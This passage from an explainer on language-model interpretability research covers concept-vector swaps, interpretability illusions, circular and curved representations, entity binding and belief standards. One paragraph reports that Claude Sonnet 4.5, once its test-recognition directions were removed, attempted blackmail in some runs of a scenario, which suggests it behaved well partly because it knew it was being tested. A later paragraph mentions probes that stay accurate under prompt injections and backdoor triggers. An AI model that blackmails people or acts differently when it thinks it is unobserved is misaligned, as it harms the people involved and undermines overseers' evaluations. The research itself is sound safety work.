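Nanda considers a related possibility for questions such as "What is the capital of the country that makes champagne?" The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city". The model could then compute "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them, without first identifying France. The difference in depth makes this unlikely for Claude, but it remains plausible for Qwen 3.6 27B, where swapping the answer worked better.

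### One swap, several questions

If a vector represents France in general, blocks that look up different facts about France should all respond to it. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" vector for the "China" vector on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time.

They then tried sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Results varied widely by category. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words.

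Swaps failed most often when the activation contained little of the original concept's J-lens vector. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, the set of points formed by combining a few J-lens vectors, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number tokens. A failed swap is consistent with either explanation.

### The small part that changes answers

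A few J-lens vectors explain only a small share of an activation, so the rest of the activation might also carry the hidden step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for each hidden step without using the lens. For "China", they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all hidden steps.

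They split each direction into a J-space part, made from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained 10–15% of the direction's variance. The table gives the results of swapping each part on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two concepts' names | 60% |
| The J-space part of the two directions | 61% |
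| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the original concept held in place in the J-space | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the J-space at its original values also keeps the old concept there. The 6% therefore shows that the model usually follows the J-space when the two parts contain different concepts, but not what the remainder could do if the J-space contained no competing concept.

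A similar difference appeared when the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainders. The team scaled both changes to the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference.

The team also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output. When the removal covered the most layers, accuracy on two-hop questions fell almost to zero. Scores on sentiment classification and the multiple-choice exam MMLU hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning, perhaps because the written steps replaced some of the hidden ones.

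### Used for one task, idle for another

Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, and Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question about it. The model then said the passage was in French. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez.

Yet the model still wrote fluent Spanish when continuing the passage, and it still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens's lists about equally often in all of these tasks, so a reader couldn't have told from the lists which answers depended on it.

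However, the swap covered only the question, so a model continuing the passage could still attend to its Spanish words. The result shows that the model did not use "Spanish" at the question tokens but may have used it at other tokens.

A second experiment used the passages with fixed-width lines and swapped numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties at every position. The model's answer for the length of a line changed from 46 to 65. When asked only for the first letter of that number, it switched from "F" to "S". The swap didn't change where the model broke lines, but the J-lens's lists contained no numbers when the model was just continuing the text, so there was little to swap. Together the two experiments make a good case, though neither is conclusive alone.

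A model can also use the same concept differently at different depths. In one test, the model was given a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and told to name either the country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector between 38% and 54% of the model's depth barely affected how well it named France when that was the task. But when it was told to name a different country, the removal made it name France by mistake about five times as often. Removing the vector in later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions.

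Two directions with almost the same label can also differ in this way. In May 2026, Anthropic described two features, found with a kind of transcoder, that both responded to "green" when the model read "What is the color of grass?". Suppressing the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second left the answer unchanged. The second feature was connected to later features for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. When the model was asked for green's hex value, suppressing this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

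The team then tested whether such connections help predict which feature will affect the model's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, where only one feature in each group changed the answer to a given prompt. A score of 0 means that it always ranked the right feature first, and guessing gives 0.5 on average. It scored 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, which are the usual basis for labels. Adding the later features that each one connects to improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the tokens each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the first score suggests that a feature's usual label is of very little help in predicting what the feature does in a given prompt.

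### Is success built in?

Researchers compute J-lens vectors from their average effect on the model's output, so we would expect swapping "Soccer" for "Rugby" to change the sport that the model says it was thinking of. The definition of the vectors explains much less of the result on two-hop questions, because the vector for "ant" is the one that makes the model more likely to say "ant", and its definition doesn't involve "6". Directions built from averages, without the lens, also changed the answers.

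Interventions on long replies are harder to interpret, because a change to one word can affect everything after it. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 had an opportunity to blackmail someone, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of replies in which the model called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before.

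The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the test. But Nanda points out that the intervention may simply have stopped the model from writing that the scenario was fake, which would itself make the model more likely to treat the scenario as real. Nanda still expects some effect beyond this, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it didn't mention a test. Single-token answers such as "6" largely avoid this problem.

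### Activations the model never produces

After the swap from "spider" to "ant", most of the activation may still represent a spider. Ordinary text would rarely, if ever, produce such a mixture of the two. Nanda also expects errors in the J-lens vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Removing an inexact vector leaves part of the concept behind, and steering harder to compensate adds more of the error.

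Damage alone can't explain the main results, since a damaged model would be unlikely to answer "6" or to give the correct capital, language and continent for China. A more serious possibility is that the intervention produces the right answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network where this happens. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output always equals x and comes entirely from the third number. The first number doesn't affect the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so the path through it is dormant.

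Their intervention, subspace patching, copies one component of an activation from another run:

h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

Suppose the input is 1, the other run's input is 5, and v combines the first two numbers equally, so v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes because the difference in the useless first number has pushed the dormant second number away from zero, but the result makes it look as though the network stores its input along v.

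Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and end with a phrase like "John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is the other person, Mary. They trained a direction in the space of one MLP block's neuron activations so that patching along it would make the model favour the wrong name. This patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but patching all of the block's neurons slightly strengthened that preference. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

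Makelov and colleagues got much better results in the residual stream. Patching one direction there reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it, and patching the whole activation reduced it by 123.6%. They argue that the stream is less prone to the illusion because everything earlier layers write at a position passes through it, while an MLP block is easy to bypass. This is some reassurance about the J-lens experiments, which change the residual stream.

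### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these cases as facts about how networks arrange information, and show that the test for an illusion can flag a direction that everyone accepts. In the small network, (0, 0, 1) is plainly the direction that carries the input. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch with this shorter vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

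This example depends on leaving the vector short. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that the remaining part spans, which amounts to stretching it to length 1, and the output then reaches 5. The remaining part of the illusory direction lies on the same line, so patching along it also gives 5, and the test can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial there, because rotating the hidden numbers can give the illusory direction the role of the faithful one.

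Makelov and colleagues have a stronger case in GPT-2, where patching the whole MLP block doesn't produce the effect. Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider a 46.7% shift large for one component, since several components often contribute to the same answer. Both teams agree that the information is in the residual stream after the same layer as the MLP, where Wu and colleagues' own direction changed the answer about 70% of the time.

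### When a part does more than the whole

One direction in GPT-2's residual stream had a larger effect than the entire activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this can happen. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of the activation add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the combined effect of the others is in the opposite direction.

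Suppose two activations differ by (1, 0), and the answer's score is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole difference raises the score by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the activation by about (0.854, 0.354), which raises the score by about 1.207. The score rises more because this also changes the second coordinate, which was the same in both activations.

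Training can favour such directions. On a movie-review task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction to make the desired answer as probable as possible. The direction had three times the effect of replacing the whole final activation. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole activation, and this held across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates a concept more cleanly.

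J-lens vectors are less exposed to this problem because they aren't trained on the answers to a particular task. But double-strength swaps push an activation further than an exchange would. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend whole-activation patching as the reference, because it involves no training and transfers only what the network itself computed. For the spider prompt, that would mean copying in the activations from a similar prompt about an ant. If the swap had a larger effect than the patch, the excess would come from the intervention and would not be evidence of how the model normally counts legs.

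## What a single direction cannot express

Steering, ablation and coordinate swaps all treat a concept as an amount along one direction. That suits "spider" better than the days of the week. The days form a cycle, so no straight line can hold all seven with each one next to both the day before it and the day after it.

### Days on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days on a circle instead. In the ideal case, day d has the coordinates

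(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7))

With Monday as day 0, the first coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. If we tilt the axis 10 degrees towards Tuesday, every day gets a different score, but the order from highest to lowest is Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Seven probes, one per day, could still identify each day, but they would not capture the calendar order.

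A feature with two coordinates could be two separate concepts, like latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues therefore call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. They searched for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder entries with similar directions. They found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They found few other examples that they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

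They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced the activation's point on the circle with another day's, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

The circle identifies the month in the question, but Llama-3.1-8B doesn't count forward by moving around it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that to name the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. When they copied the sum from the prompt "6+8=" into questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying from the August question into addition prompts tended to produce 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the sum.

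The points between days may not mean anything either. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday, suggesting that positions on the circle might also represent the time of day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) measured these shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by about a minute. An equally large step outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

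Uncertainty between two days didn't produce activations on the arc between them either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle. So the circle seems to represent seven separate states. Days are separate in the calendar too, so the result may not apply to quantities that vary continuously, such as colour.

### Why a character count needs a curve

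Many texts have lines of a fixed maximum width, and a model continuing such a text must decide when to start a new line. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, "tin" fits on the line after "element with atomic number 50, also called", but "aluminum" doesn't fit when the atomic number is 13. The model has to track how many characters are on the line so far, compare that with the line width, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word.

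Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each line length from 1 to 150 characters. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A single direction therefore misses part of how the model represents line length, even though a linear probe predicts the character count from the activation after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985.

A straight line would make large counts hard to tell apart. Suppose the model stored a count of n as n units along one direction, plus a fixed 10 units along another. Normalisation removes the vector's length, so later blocks mostly respond to its angle. Counts of 1 and 2 would differ by 5.6 degrees, but 149 and 150 would differ by only 0.03 degrees. On a curve, all the activations can have similar lengths while neighbouring counts stay distinguishable.

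A line would also make it hard to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by a dot product. If the count c and the width w were single numbers, the head could only multiply them, and c × w keeps growing as the line fills up, with no peak near the end. Suppose instead that each lies on a circle, at an angle of c or w degrees. A head that rotates the count by 5 degrees computes

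cos(w − c − 5)

This is largest when exactly five characters remain. The heads in Claude do something similar with the real curves. Before a head's matrices act, the vectors for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the vector for each count lines up almost perfectly with the vector for a slightly larger width. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

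Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word are represented in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a single weighted sum can indicate whether the word fits. On real text, such a sum predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the activation's component in that subspace with the average component for another count changed where the model broke the line. The single-direction probe predicts the count accurately but does not capture the curve that makes the comparison possible. A curve like this could also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke lines in about the right place even though no numbers appeared in the Jacobian lens's lists.

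### Uncertainty as a shape

Some concepts are sets of probabilities. Suppose a hidden process is always in one of three states, and an observer who sees only its output wants to know which. The observer's belief consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, which we can draw as a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. Mathematicians call the triangle and its higher-dimensional versions simplexes. A direction for the first state could show that its probability is 0.4, but not how the other 0.6 is split between the remaining two.

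Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer on the output of such a process. After each token x, an ideal observer would update the list of probabilities η by

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while producing x. Repeated updates fold the triangle into itself, so the possible beliefs form a fractal. Linear regression on the transformer's 64-dimensional final activations recovered this fractal in a plane. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the regression could not have produced it from arbitrary data. The team did not test whether the model uses these beliefs.

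The shape also matters for interventions. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the model learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. As the mean rose from 300 to 700, the activations followed a curve. Steering halfway along the straight line between the ends of this curve moved the predictions towards a mean of 500 but also made them much more spread out. Steering along the curve largely preserved the spread.

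If a concept's activations lie on a circle, moving in a single direction from one to another leaves the circle. For example, the point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) on the unit circle is (0.5, 0.5), which lies inside the circle, where we would not expect the model to produce activations.

These interventions took place in the last layer. Gupta and colleagues found that steering around the circle of days looks smooth near the output but moves in steps when it starts in an early layer, so smooth results in the last layer are weak evidence about the rest of the network. The evidence for a continuous curve is stronger for means than for days, because Llama also produced activations for intermediate means. But Sarfati and colleagues tested only numerical prompts, and nobody knows whether a belief such as "this is a test" has a similar shape.

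### Hierarchies, and what remains of the linear hypothesis

Concepts also form hierarchies. Osaka, for example, is in Japan, which is in Eastern Asia. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) fitted a linear map from "child" activations to "parent" activations for each level of five hierarchies. Inverting these maps gave a direction for each parent, such as "part of Japan". In Llama 3.1 8B, the accuracy of choosing the parent with the highest dot product ranged from 52% for research topics to 93% for organisations. The test covered only relations that the model already knew.

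Subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's worked in 35–67% of cases, depending on the hierarchy. After the edit, the model treated Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player, but it still treated LeBron James as a basketball player. The maps needed about 150 to 250 of the several thousand dimensions, mostly different ones for each hierarchy. Each parent thus has a direction, but the hierarchy is represented by the relationships among many directions.

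Circles, curves and hierarchies might seem to refute the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues separate two claims in it: that each concept lies along a line, and that an activation is a sum of a few concepts. The circles contradict only the first. Their revised version is

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each fᵢ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a day, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in a small subspace nearly perpendicular to the others. If every list has one entry, this is the original hypothesis. The revision widens the hypothesis from lines to subspaces, and linear methods still work within those subspaces. Linear regression found the fractal, and a probe with two outputs can read the circle.

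Sarfati and colleagues could not reconstruct the activations for all combinations of mean and spread by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread. This result is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. We could still describe the activations as a sum if we treated mean and spread as a single joint concept, but if we may merge any concepts whose contributions don't add, it is hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis.

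### Who did what

"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" involve the same concepts, so a list of concepts can't distinguish them. A model must also track which things belong together, which researchers call binding.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. They proposed that the model adds a tag to each item, with matching tags for the two items in a pair:

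activation at a name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at a country = g(country) + c(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, and the vectors b(k) and c(k) don't depend on which names or countries the text mentions. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

For example, let "France" be (1, 0, 0) and "Thailand" (0, 1, 0), and let the country tag be zero for the first pair and (0, 0, 1) for the second. The two activations are then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Exchanging the tags gives (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). A probe for "France" still gives 1 for the first country and 0 for the second, but the activations now represent Alice as living in Thailand.

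Feng and Steinhardt made this exchange in LLaMA 30B, using the average difference between the two tags. Accuracy on the original pairs fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Exchanging the names' tags as well restored it to at least 97%, because both halves of each pair then matched again. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. Tags also carried over between tasks. In a test with three pairs, where guessing gives 33%, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on questions about cities, compared with 88% for the city task's own tags. At least one question-answering task used another mechanism.

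*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) uses binding to decode whole statements. From "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probes aim to recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple templates, but they also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. When prompt injections, hidden triggers from training or gender stereotypes made the models answer wrongly, the decoded statements still matched the text. The tests covered a fixed list of relations and values, so the method can't yet decode an arbitrary sentence.

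Later work suggests that models rely on more than a simple tag. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that retrieval by an item's place in the order works well near the start and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where models also rely on the identity of the item or its partner. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) adds an index for the relation. In its rerun of the gender test, Feng and colleagues' method helped most when the text contradicted the stereotype.

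A shared tag can link Alice to France, but it can only show that the dog and the cat belong to the same chase. The model also needs an index for the relation to record which animal chased the other. The experiments on cities did not test such roles.

### Whose judgement?

Even a correctly decoded statement does not show who believes it. Suppose a lens lists "danger" while a model reads about a nervous passenger on a bridge. The model may have judged the bridge unsafe, or it may be tracking the passenger's fear. The user may have expressed the worry, or the text may be about accidents. To separate these possibilities, experimenters would need prompts in which only some of them hold, such as one with a calm passenger on a bridge that the narrator describes as cracked.

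Propositional probes aim to recover what the text states, not whether the model takes it to be true. WorksAs(Greg, nurse) is the correct reading even if the model has reason to think that Greg is lying. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when it answers accordingly, but they note that this is shorthand. Models might link a view to the person who holds it in the same way that they link Alice to France, but the binding experiments used facts about things like cities and shapes, not opinions.

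*Still no lie detector for LLMs* argues that models may well track the truth where this helps them achieve other goals, and that whether they have beliefs is largely an empirical question. To answer it, one needs a standard. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed four conditions in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024): accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. We can apply them to a "truth" direction of the kind that linear probes find:

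- Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know. Truth probes often manage this on simple statements like those they learned from.
- Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If "Paris is in France" scores as true, "Paris is not in France" should score as false. Truth probes often fail on such negations.
- Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. The factuality probe that reversed during a conversation about consciousness did not meet this condition.
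- Use requires the model to act on what the state represents. If an intervention makes "the bridge is unsafe" register as true, the model should recommend another route as well as answer "true" when asked.

Truth directions clearly meet only the first condition, and only on familiar kinds of text. There is better evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses its test-awareness direction, since subtracting it changed the model's behavior. Researchers would still need to show that the direction's readings are coherent and work across different kinds of test before calling it a belief.

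The conditions also don't fully settle whose belief a state would be. A direction for "true for the character I am playing" could be coherent and guide everything the model writes in that role. An experimenter would have to change the role and check whether the reading stayed the same.

### How much one activation holds

An activation belongs to one layer and one position, while the computation behind an answer may involve many layers and positions. Shai and colleagues found an extreme case with a process that repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Linear regression could not recover the observer's belief from any single layer. It succeeded on the activations from all layers joined into one vector, although a longer vector also gives a regression more freedom to fit. Some of these beliefs predict the same next token and differ only about later ones, so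 the last layer can discard the difference.

Information can also be spread across token positions. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts in which the contents of seven boxes change. Probes did not find the contents of all the boxes in Llama-3.1-70B's activations at the final token. The model may not need to store them all there, because it could attend to the relevant sentences once a question names a box.

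Whether an activation contains a "thought" depends on what the word means. If a thought is an intermediate idea that contributes to an answer, the evidence is good, as the swap from "spider" to "ant" shows. If it is a statement, such as "Alice lives in France", the evidence covers only simple pairs in short texts, and the model spreads even these over several positions. Following a line of thought takes several readings, such as 21, 42, 49 in Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic. There is much less evidence that a reading shows what the model itself believes. None of these experiments tests whether a model has conscious thoughts.
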